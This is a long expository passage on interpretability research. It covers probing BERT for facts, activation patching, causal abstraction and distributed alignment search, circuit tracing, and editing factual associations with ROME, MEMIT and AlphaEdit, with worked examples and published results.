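BERT's training task also gave researchers an easy way to test its knowledge. Petroni and colleagues, in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), turned facts from existing databases into sentences with one word missing, such as "Dante was born in ___". On their largest set of facts, the large version of BERT ranked the right word first about 32% of the time, close to the score of a conventional system that extracted facts from text and had help recognising names.

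The score depends on how the question is worded. Jiang and colleagues generated other phrasings automatically and combined the best ones, which raised accuracy on the same kind of test from 31.1% to 39.6%. A wrong answer may therefore mean only that the question was phrased badly for the model.

A correct answer can also be misleading evidence of what BERT has learned. Poerner and colleagues found that BERT tends to predict that a person with an Italian-sounding name is Italian, even when this is false. Such guesses are often correct, so they raise BERT's score even when it has learned nothing about the person. Ettinger found that BERT ignored negation, completing both "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___" with "bird". Other researchers found that BERT could predict that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but not that houses are bigger than people.

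Large generative models answer far more of these questions, and users can ask them directly. But it is still hard to separate a model's knowledge from the effects of wording. In published studies, negation has also remained relatively difficult for models. Graichen and colleagues found that it was among the areas of grammar where accuracy was below average, though their data end in July 2025 and include many small models.

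### Outliers and random seeds

Two further findings affect how far any of these studies can be trusted. First, a few of the numbers in BERT's vectors are far larger than the rest. In *BERT Busters* (2021), Kovaleva and colleagues switched off these outlier dimensions by disabling less than 0.0001% of the model's weights, and its performance fell sharply. Switching off the same number of ordinary dimensions had almost no effect.

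Outliers can distort any method that compares vectors. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, although only their first numbers match. This may partly explain why earlier researchers found that BERT's vectors for unrelated words were surprisingly similar.

Newer models also have outliers, but their size varies. Li and Subramani recorded values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, compared with 30–40 in Llama 3 8B. In the Qwen model, a handful of directions accounted for over 90% of the variation between vectors, but probes could still identify the inflection of words accurately. In 2024, Sun and colleagues linked the largest outliers to attention sinks because the two tend to occur on the same tokens.

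Studies of BERT also showed that two training runs can produce models that look equally good but behave differently. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the copies on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

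All 100 copies started from the same pre-trained BERT, so the experiment didn't show how much the original training run mattered. To make that easier to study, Sellam and colleagues released the MultiBERTs in 2021, a set of 25 models trained from scratch with different random seeds. Most of the studies in this section had used Google's released models, each from a single training run. A researcher who finds a head that tracks direct objects in one of Google's models can now check whether the 25 MultiBERTs have one too.

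## How can an explanation of a network be tested by intervening on it?

Even if an attention head tracks direct objects in all 25 MultiBERTs, it may not affect what any of them predicts. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the head's activity while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. In 2020, groups at Harvard, the Technion, Stanford and elsewhere began turning such experiments into general methods. The most ambitious of these methods test a whole explanation by comparing the effect of each change with the effect the explanation predicts.

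### Direct and indirect effects

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) borrowed a method from the statistics of cause and effect. Suppose a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects their disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. In a network, the input corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head to the aspirin.

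Their case study was gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" was 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect is the relative change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. Two further runs separate the part that passes through a given neuron:

- For the indirect effect, keep "nurse" in the prompt, but set the neuron to the value it has when the prompt contains "man".
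- For the direct effect, change the prompt to "man", but hold the neuron at the value it had for "nurse".

Researchers can run a network on the same sentence with and without an intervention, so they can calculate the intervention's effects directly. Doctors have to estimate a drug's effects from a population because they can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

In the small version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as large an effect as changing all of them, and changing about 4% of the neurons had as large an effect as changing every neuron. On the same sentences, the total effect was 112 for the trained model and 0.12 for an untrained copy, so the bias came from training.

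Many of the other components reduced the bias, so the strongest few could match the total effect while the rest partly cancelled each other out. Testing components one at a time can also miss most of an effect. The separate effects of all the neurons added up to 4.0, but changing them together had an effect of 112.3.

### Activation patching

These experiments use an operation now usually called activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base).

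The result depends on the choice of source. "Nurse" and "man" differ in gender, but only one of them is a profession, so some of the measured effect may have nothing to do with bias. Some researchers paste in zeros or an average over many inputs instead. Zeros are convenient but can put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. Causal tracing, the variant used to locate facts, starts from a noisy input.

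The direction of the patch matters too. Pasting an activation from a successful run into a failed one tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer. Pasting from a failed run into a successful one tests whether the original activation is necessary, though a backup elsewhere in the network can make it seem unnecessary.

Patching one activation shows how much it matters, but not what it represents. The Stanford group took up that question.

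### Testing an algorithm against a network

Their theory, causal abstraction, defines when a simple algorithm correctly describes what a complicated network does. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* sets out a test in three stages. The researchers write down an algorithm with explicit intermediate variables. They then choose an alignment, which assigns each variable to a location in the network. Finally, they make the same swap in the algorithm and the network, and check whether the outputs agree. This swap is an interchange intervention, the Stanford name for activation patching between two inputs.

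The paper's example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might add the first two and then add the third:

S = x + y
output = S + z

The hypothesis is that the network stores S at some location L. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base, where the output is 6, and (4, 5, 6) as the source, where S is 9. Putting the source's S into the algorithm's run on the base gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researchers then paste the network's activation at L from the source run into the base run. The result can distinguish between several hypotheses about L:

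| What L contributes to the output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| x only, while y and z travel elsewhere | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The whole sum, which the output copies | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |
| Nothing | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

One success could be luck. With digits from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs, and the hypothesis holds exactly only if

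algorithm(base, S from source) = network(base, L from source)

for every pair. The location that holds z has to pass the same test. The algorithm is then a causal abstraction of the network. The network can contain far more connections than the algorithm, as long as swapping the aligned parts has the predicted effects.

The last row includes the case where L contains x + y but the network doesn't use it, which a probe can't detect. If a network adds 3 + 4 in one unit and 5 + 2 in another, integrated gradients, an input attribution method, gives both units a score of 7 even though they combine different inputs, while swaps can distinguish them.

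### Two experiments on language inference

The first interchange interventions tested how BERT handles negation. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) used 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "Holding flowers" implies "holding plants", but adding "not" reverses the implication, so "not holding plants" implies "not holding flowers". A simple algorithm solves every case by finding how the two words are related and reversing the relation if the sentence contains "not".

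A BERT model trained only on general inference examples correctly answered 94.4% of the cases without negation and 2.2% of those with it. After further training on negated examples, it handled both kinds. To test whether it now used the algorithm, the researchers chose one promising location, in the third layer above the changed word, and ran a swap for every pair of examples, about seven million swaps. They then searched for groups of examples in which every swap had the predicted result, and found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples.

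If the swaps had random effects, even one group larger than 20 would be extremely unlikely, so BERT had learned something like the algorithm for these examples. But the group of 98 is less than 4% of the dataset and involved only 13 of the 69 more specific words. The search was not exhaustive, and BERT may store the relation in different places for different sentences.

The 2021 experiment used harder sentence pairs, such as ones combining "every", "not every", adjectives and negation. A BERT model got 88.5% of them right, and a BiLSTM, an older kind of network, got 46.3%. The algorithm compares matching phrases in the two sentences and combines the results step by step. For almost every step, the researchers found a location in BERT where swaps agreed with the algorithm on a substantial subset of 1,000 examples. The subsets for the BiLSTM were much smaller. Probes detected the relation between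 the object phrases at nearly every location the researchers examined, but swaps confirmed it at only a few of them.

The researchers had also trained both networks on labels for the intermediate phrases. Without those labels, BERT's accuracy fell to 54.5%. This extra training makes it less surprising that BERT represented the intermediate steps, and makes the result weaker evidence that a network trained only on final answers would find the same algorithm.

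### Finding variables spread across neurons

These experiments aligned each variable with a whole vector or a set of neurons. A network may instead store a variable in a direction that runs through many neurons, as in the rotated image classifier of Bau and colleagues. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrated the problem with a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

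h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, where a positive number means "true"

For the input (0, 1), h is (−0.34, 0.94), and for (1, 1) it is (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the first input of (0, 1) with that of (1, 1) should change the answer to "true". But replacing h₁ with its value for (1, 1) gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false". If the researchers first rotate h back by 20 degrees, swap the first coordinate, and undo the rotation, the output is 0.08, which is "true", so the algorithm was right and the first swap failed because the alignment was wrong.

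Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically. Each swap replaces the base activation h_base with

h_new = R⁻¹(M ∘ R h_source + (1 − M) ∘ R h_base)

where R is the rotation, M is a list of ones and zeros marking the coordinates assigned to the variable, and ∘ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Gradient descent adjusts R until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's, with the network's own weights frozen. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the two outputs agree.

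The researchers tried distributed alignment search on a small network that sees two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs are equal or both are unequal. The answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but "false" for (A, B, C, C). The natural algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the results. In the first layer, distributed alignment search reached an accuracy of 1.00, compared with 0.60 for a brute-force search through groups of neurons. These scores came from the swaps used for training and were the best of three attempts.

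An explanation can score perfectly and still misdescribe what the network represents. In a second experiment, the method found a perfect alignment between BERT and a variable for whether one word implies another. But when Geiger and colleagues divided that part of the activation further, it separated almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. BERT had stored both words, and later layers could compute the relation from them. The equality variable in the small network did not split in this way, which is much better evidence that the network had computed a relation.

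### How Alpaca checks a price

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied a faster version of the search to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. This version learned the number of coordinates along with the rotation, whereas the earlier method needed a separate search for each possible number.

Alpaca had to answer "yes" only if a price lay between two limits, and was right about 85% of the time. The researchers compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly and so give the same answers on ordinary inputs, but that swaps could distinguish. Suppose the base has limits of $1.30 and $8.55 and a price of $3.50, so the answer is "yes". The source has limits of $4.00 and $9.00 and a price of $2.00.

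If the variable is "the price is above the lower limit", swapping in its value from the source, where it is false, should change the answer to "no". Another algorithm calculates the midpoint of the limits and checks whether the price is close enough to it. Swapping in the source's midpoint of $6.50 leaves the base's price $3.00 away, within the base's allowed $3.63, so the answer should stay "yes".

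| Algorithm's intermediate variables | Accuracy with a random rotation | Best accuracy after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Above the lower limit? | About 0.50 | At least 0.85 |
| Above the lower limit? Below the upper limit? | About 0.50 | At least 0.85 |
| Midpoint of the limits | About 0.60 | About 0.72 |
| The two limits as one unit | About 0.60 | About 0.72 |

This is good evidence that Alpaca checks the limits. The comparison with rival algorithms matters because the rotation has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, and a search that flexible can also raise the score of a wrong hypothesis. The search raised the scores of both rejected hypotheses by about 0.12.

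### Tracing a circuit

While the Stanford group started with an algorithm and looked for its variables in the network, other researchers started with the network's parts and asked which ones carried out a behaviour. Barez and colleagues compare the search for these groups of parts, called circuits, to 1990s work that extracted finite-state automata (simple machines with a fixed list of states) from recurrent networks.

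In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, traced the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to continue "Mary and John went to the shop. Mary gave a book to" with "John". The published circuit contained 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "Mary" has appeared before. Others pass this information to a last group of heads, which therefore attends to "John" instead and copies it to the output.

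Ordinary patching couldn't show which heads pass what information to which later components, because changing one head affects everything after it. The researchers used path patching, which changes a head's contribution only as it enters one chosen later component and holds the other routes fixed. To test the finished circuit, they replaced the heads outside it with average activations, and the model kept about 87% of its preference for the right name. Removing the heads that copy the name had surprisingly little effect, because backup heads took over.

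Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood introduced in the same year, tests whether the details an explanation treats as irrelevant really are irrelevant. In the addition example, (1, 2, 3) and (0, 3, 7) have the same partial sum. If the explanation is correct, the network should still output 6 for (1, 2, 3) when its activation at L is replaced with the one from (0, 3, 7). The method makes many such replacements at once, throughout the network, and measures how much of the original performance remains. A drop in performance counts against the explanation. Performance that stays high is less conclusive, because an explanation that treats hardly anything as irrelevant permits few replacements and passes easily.

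Tracing circuits by hand took months, so Conmy and colleagues automated part of the work in 2023. Their program starts at the output and works backwards through the connections between components. It replaces the value each connection carries with the value from a different input, and deletes the connection if the output barely changes. On a task in which GPT-2 had to complete a year with a later one, the program kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. Agreement with the earlier circuit was a useful check, but it doesn't prove that either circuit is complete.

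### The return of the gradient

Patching thousands of connections one at a time is slow, even on a small model, so researchers often estimate the effects with attribution patching, which multiplies each planned change by a gradient.

This method uses largely the same mathematics as saliency maps, but applies it inside the network. If the patch sets an activation to zero, the formula becomes gradient times input with the sign reversed. It has the same weakness as saliency maps when the change is large, and researchers reused the remedies developed for them. In 2024, Hanna and colleagues found more faithful circuits with integrated gradients, and relevance patching later borrowed the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation.

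Researchers can use the gradient to pick out a few hundred candidates and then run the actual patch on each, which also shows how accurate the gradient estimates were.

### A successful swap through an unused route

Searching for a direction creates a problem that swapping whole activations doesn't have. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described what they called an interpretability illusion, and their simplest example is a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

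h = (x, 0, x)
output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The third unit alone carries x to the output. The first also contains x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

If x = 1 is the base and x = 5 is the source, swapping only the part of the activation along the direction (1, 1, 0) changes the base activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, although the direction leaves out the third unit, which normally carries the information. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and the swap adds half of that difference to the second unit, which is normally dormant but affects the output. Makelov and colleagues found similar cases in language models, in the task with Mary and John and in factual recall.

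Wu and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2024 that the definition was too broad, because it would also reject explanations that everyone finds reasonable. They also argued that the cases in real models came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their alignments. Geiger co-authored both the reply and the later conference version of the paper it criticised.

The example's arithmetic is undisputed, and it shows that a successful swap doesn't always locate the mechanism the network normally uses. The second unit is never 2 on any real input, so the experiment forced the network into a state it doesn't reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses this general concern. Two sensible precautions are to compare the activations after a swap with ordinary ones, and to check whether the supposed variable still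 works when the search leaves out units that the output ignores.

### Can any algorithm fit any network?

A rotation is a fairly restricted way to look for variables. The definition of causal abstraction also permits curved and much more complicated maps, provided they can be reversed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the maps are unrestricted, practically any algorithm that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with a network that solves it, so passing the test is almost no evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

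The theorem's most important technical conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that each layer can still produce every possible output. The first condition means that an activation identifies the input exactly. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore recover the input, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and return an activation that makes the network give that output. The map then performs all of the algorithm's computation. Tiago Pimentel, a co-author, had made a similar argument about probes in 2020.

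The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters to test an algorithm for the task with two names. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy was essentially 100% for models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with trained versions of the two smallest models, which had never learned the task.

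This is a null-model test, and the unrestricted method fails it badly. Geiger and colleagues had run a milder version in 2023, searching for rotations in random networks. The search found nothing in small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. They took the results as evidence that the method can't construct new behaviour from random structure. In hindsight, the rise in accuracy was also a reason for concern, because large language models have very wide layers.

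Stanford's published alignments used rotations, so the theorem doesn't refute them. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of a linear map roughly followed the model's own progress on the task, while a complex non-linear map scored nearly 100% throughout training. This is a good reason to trust the linear results more. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they can also learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly, but they admit that they have no principled way to justify a limit on the map's complexity.

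Defenders of causal abstraction also answer that an alignment should be judged by what it predicts in new cases. Geiger, Harding and Icard argued in 2025 that the question of what a network computes is tied to questions about generalisation. The critics' own results support this, because their non-linear map failed on names that had not appeared in its training. An ordinary held-out test had not exposed the problem because it reused the same names in new sentences. An alignment that works on new names, wordings and tasks is therefore much more convincing than one with a perfect score on familiar examples, whatever kind of map it uses.

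A restricted map that generalises may still not be the only one. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that several different algorithms can align with the same network. Alpaca is a mild example, since the algorithm with one limit and the algorithm with two both passed, but they are compatible because the second describes more of the computation. When two successful explanations conflict, researchers can look for a swap for which they predict different outputs. If no such swap exists, the choice between them makes no difference to any prediction about the network, though one may still be easier to understand.

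### Comparing the methods

In 2025, Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which made it easier to compare these methods on the same models and tasks. In the part that tests methods for finding circuits, attribution patching and methods that learn which connections to keep did best, and integrated gradients improved attribution patching's estimates. Relevance patching has since outperformed the other attribution methods.

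The other part tests methods for finding a variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Distributed alignment search performed best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. As in the comparison with probes, sparse autoencoders were at a disadvantage because they learn their features without using information about the task, while distributed alignment search trains on swaps much like those used for scoring in the benchmark.

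## Does locating a fact in a model make it possible to edit that fact?

Activation patching changes a model's activations during a single run but not its weights. Meng and colleagues used it to trace where GPT models recall facts, then edited the weights there. One such edit made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Later experiments showed that a successful edit doesn't prove the tracing found where the model stores the fact, although many readers had taken it as proof.

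### Feed-forward layers as memories

In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues at Tel Aviv University proposed that a transformer's MLP layers, also known as feed-forward layers, work like a lookup table. An MLP layer computes

m = W_out · f(W_in · z)

where z is the incoming vector and f is a simple function such as a rectifier. Each neuron has a row of weights in W_in, which determines what activates it, and a column in W_out, which is the vector it adds to the residual stream. Geva and colleagues called the row a key and the column a value. The layer compares z with thousands of keys and adds up the values, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

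"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 neurons, people read the 25 pieces of text that activated it most and found at least one repeated pattern, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. In the upper layers, the word that a neuron's output weights most favored matched the word that followed its most activating text in up to 3.5% of cases. This rate is far above chance, but it is weak support for the idea that one neuron stores one fact.

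Meng and colleagues kept the idea of a memory but treated all of a layer's hidden activations together as one key, k = f(W_in · z), which W_out maps to a value. An association can therefore involve every neuron in the layer.

### Causal tracing

To find which layers matter, they added noise to the subject's name, restored residual-stream vectors from the normal run one at a time, each at one token and one layer, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. They did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completes correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a late-layer vector near the end of the prompt recovered much of the lost probability, as one would expect just before the prediction. Surprisingly, restoring a vector at an earlier site, layer 15 at the subject's last token ("Tower" in this example),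 also raised the average, to 15.0%.

They then froze the MLP layers at that token in their noisy state. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers now had much less effect, while restoring one in higher layers still worked. This is good evidence that the MLP layers in between do something essential with the subject's name.

The method can't identify which of those layers is responsible. Restoring one MLP layer's output had almost no effect, so the researchers restored ten consecutive layers at a time, about a fifth of the network. The average effect peaked when the window was centred on layer 17. In some cases, such as "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last token of the name. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda showed that replacing the subject with another name can give different results from adding noise to it.

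### Writing a new value for one key

Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers take in a subject and add its properties to the residual stream, and that attention later copies the property needed to complete the prompt. They also suggested that any of these layers could store any fact equally well. To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single layer's W_out.

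Suppose training has produced the matrix W that best turns the existing keys K into their values V, by minimising ‖WK − V‖². Then

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

The edited matrix Ŵ should do as well as possible on the old pairs while turning the new key k* into exactly the new value v*. Adding this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, the vector Λ, gives

Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for K Kᵀ, leaves

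Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)

The change is one column multiplied by one row, so it is a rank-one matrix. Nobody has the original keys, but the formula needs only C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text.

A tiny layer shows what C does. Let the key be (1, 1) for the Eiffel Tower and (1, 0) for the Louvre, and let the value (1, 0) mean Paris and (0, 1) mean Rome. Both keys currently give Paris. Suppose other text uses the first coordinate more heavily, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. C⁻¹k* is then (0.25, 1), and the edit gives

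| | Eiffel Tower | Louvre |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Edit that ignores C | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| ROME's edit | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.2) |

Both edits change the tower's stored location to Rome. The edit that ignores C leaves the Louvre's location halfway between the two cities, while ROME's edit puts most of the change on the coordinate that other keys use less.

In the real edit, k* is the key at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", averaged over 50 short random openings. The researchers use gradient descent to find v*, an MLP output that makes "Rome" the likely completion. A penalty discourages any change in what the model predicts after "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower.

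"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tests ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements built for this purpose. The table gives results for GPT-J on 2,000 of them. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. Neighbouring facts, such as which city the Louvre is in, should keep their old answers.

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts kept |
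|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

ROME was the only method tested that did well in all three columns, which is impressive for a change to one matrix. But the measure is lenient, because "Rome" can be more probable than "Paris" without the model writing "Rome".

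The researchers also tried editing at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and generalised best around layer 18, close to where the tracing results peaked. They took this match as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

### From one fact to ten thousand

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to many facts at once. Their version, MEMIT, spreads each change over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It first finds the vector that the residual stream would need at layer 8 to produce the new answer. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the missing difference, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on, so that all six contribute about equally. For a whole batch of new keys K₁, the change to a layer is

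Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where R is the gap between the desired and current values, and C₀ plays the role of C, scaled to set how much the old associations count. MEMIT no longer forces each new value to be exact. It looks for the best compromise between old and new associations.

Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 correct facts into GPT-J and compared MEMIT with ROME, applied one fact at a time:

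| Method | Edited questions | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| ROME | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

ROME had wrecked the model by this point, while MEMIT had not. But the last column is a weak test of side effects because it uses randomly chosen facts, and an edit is more likely to damage facts about similar subjects.

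### Edits work where tracing finds nothing

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best at the layer where the trace is strongest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited it at nine layers. Many traces peaked well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example at layers 1–3 or 16–20.

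They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, a stronger trace went with slightly worse edits (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. They then measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor could explain:

| Factor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
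| Strength of the trace | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both together | 94.8% |

ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation to explain. That makes the table less informative than it looks, but it is also the most damaging part of the result, because an edit that succeeds at almost every layer can't confirm that any one layer is special.

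Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other models, data and measures, including success on paraphrases and damage to neighbouring facts. They then made the editing task more like tracing. Instead of inserting a false fact, they tried erasing the true one, strengthening it, making the model give the answer it gives under noise, and making it give the right answer despite the noise. With four editing methods, including MEMIT and fine-tuning, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. It helped most clearly in the last task, which has little practical use, and even there, editing an early-to-middle layer regardless of the trace worked better than using the trace to choose a layer.

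This doesn't contradict the match that Meng and colleagues found, because they averaged over facts. On average, traces can be strongest and edits can work best in the middle layers, even if the strength of a particular fact's trace doesn't help predict where to edit that fact.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit overrides the stored fact instead of replacing it. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough push towards "Rome" at one layer can outweigh what five or ten other layers contribute. A successful edit therefore shows that the chosen weights can change the answer, but not that the model used them to produce the original answer or that other weights would have worked less well.

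### Responses to the dispute

Makelov, Lange and Nanda gave a more detailed explanation in 2023. They showed that swaps along a direction can succeed through a normally dormant route and that, for facts, such a swap has roughly the same effect as a rank-one edit. ROME can therefore succeed at a layer by opening a route that the model doesn't normally use.

In 2025, Wang and Veitch used randomly chosen places in a model as a baseline for editing a different behaviour, truthfulness. The best edit they found at those places could work as well as training the whole model. They concluded that a successful local edit is little or no evidence that the behaviour is localised there.

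Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to find which activations carry information about a fact. They credit it with revealing the role of MLP layers at the subject's last token, which is also a better place to edit than other tokens. There is much less support for the claim, based on causal tracing, that a given fact is stored in the weights of a few particular layers.

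Researchers have also moved away from tracing a fact before editing it. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, skipped the tracing and used ROME at its software's default layer to edit moral judgements. ROME's algebra also works for any matrix that turns keys into values, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied it to a language model that isn't a transformer.

### What an edited model gets wrong

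The model retrieves ROME's new value only when the text produces the right key, which usually requires naming the subject. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that their edits work in one direction. For example, editing the model to place the Space Needle in another city doesn't change its answer when it is asked for Seattle's iconic landmark.

*But is it really in Rome*, an informal investigation using GPT-2 and GPT-J, collected examples of edits that failed to carry over to prompts describing the same fact differently. After an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model completed a prompt about the famous tower in Rome with the Colosseum, and it still named the Eiffel Tower as the tower in Paris. After another edit changed an actress's native language from French to English, the model used English if the prompt gave her name, but not if it described her by one of her films. Edits can also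 spread too far. After an edit moved the Louvre to Rome, the model answered "Rome" when a prompt mentioned the Louvre and then asked where Barack Obama was from.

Larger benchmarks soon found more such cases. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues tested edited models on questions that require several facts, such as who is married to the British prime minister after an edit has changed who the prime minister is. Before the edits, GPT-J answered 43.4% of these multi-step questions correctly. After MEMIT edits, it recalled nearly all the new facts when asked directly but answered only 8.1% of the multi-step questions correctly. The same year, Cohen and colleagues built a test of 5,000 edits and their logical consequences. On this test, putting the new fact in the prompt did better than any of the methods that changed the weights.

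One likely reason is that, in a multi-step question, the model may not identify the prime minister until after the edited layer, when it can no longer retrieve the new value.

Damage also accumulates with successive edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited GPT-J repeatedly, using up to 2,000 CounterFact examples for MEMIT. With both ROME and MEMIT, the model's accuracy on neighbouring facts fell steadily. A single bad ROME edit could also break the model abruptly, though MEMIT was more resistant to this. Gupta and Anumanchipalli later traced these sudden failures to ROME's code, which used two different versions of the key in the same formula. Correcting this prevented the collapse.

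The usual scores had also exaggerated how well edits work in ordinary use. Many tests gave the model the earlier words of the correct answer before checking each later one, and stopped at the correct answer's length. If the right answer is "New York City", a model tested this way sees "New York" before it has to predict "City", even if it would have started with "Boston". In 2025, Yang and colleagues let edited models answer questions freely, without this help. Average success was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports, and the methods failed badly after 1,000 edits in a row.

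### Protecting the other facts

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2024, deals mainly with accumulated damage. It restricts each change to directions that the keys of other facts hardly use. If P is a projection onto those directions, then

(W + ΔP) K₀ ≈ W K₀

where K₀ contains the keys to protect. In the two-number example, the Louvre's key (1, 0) doesn't use the second coordinate. An edit confined to that coordinate moves the Eiffel Tower all the way to Rome and leaves the Louvre exactly where it was. A real layer has no completely unused directions, so the protection is only approximate.

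After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. Neighbouring facts were correct in 89.5% of cases before any edits, 67.9% after AlphaEdit and 51.6% after MEMIT. AlphaEdit is a large improvement, but the model still lost about a quarter of the neighbouring facts it had got right. *CaseEdit* (2025) has since applied this kind of editing to commonsense knowledge in small models.

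The projection doesn't help with implied facts, because the new value still depends on a key for the named subject. When a country has a new prime minister, putting that fact in the prompt is usually better than editing the model. Editing makes more sense for a small correction with few consequences, or as an experiment, which is how Meng and colleagues presented ROME.

They also warned that people could use editing to plant misinformation in a model. But *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that ROME's rank-one edits leave a pattern in a weight matrix that can help identify the edited layer and the kind of fact changed.

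### How models recall facts

The tracing results had more influence on research into how models recall facts. In 2023, Geva and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Tel Aviv University blocked attention between chosen positions to see when information moved. Their account has three steps:

- Early MLP layers add many properties of the subject at its last token, before the model has read which one the prompt asks for.
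- Information about the requested relation, such as "is located in", moves to the end of the prompt.
- Attention heads there pick out the matching property. Some of these heads' own weights also link subjects to their properties.

This supports Meng and colleagues' general account, but it also means the MLP layers don't hold all the relevant knowledge.

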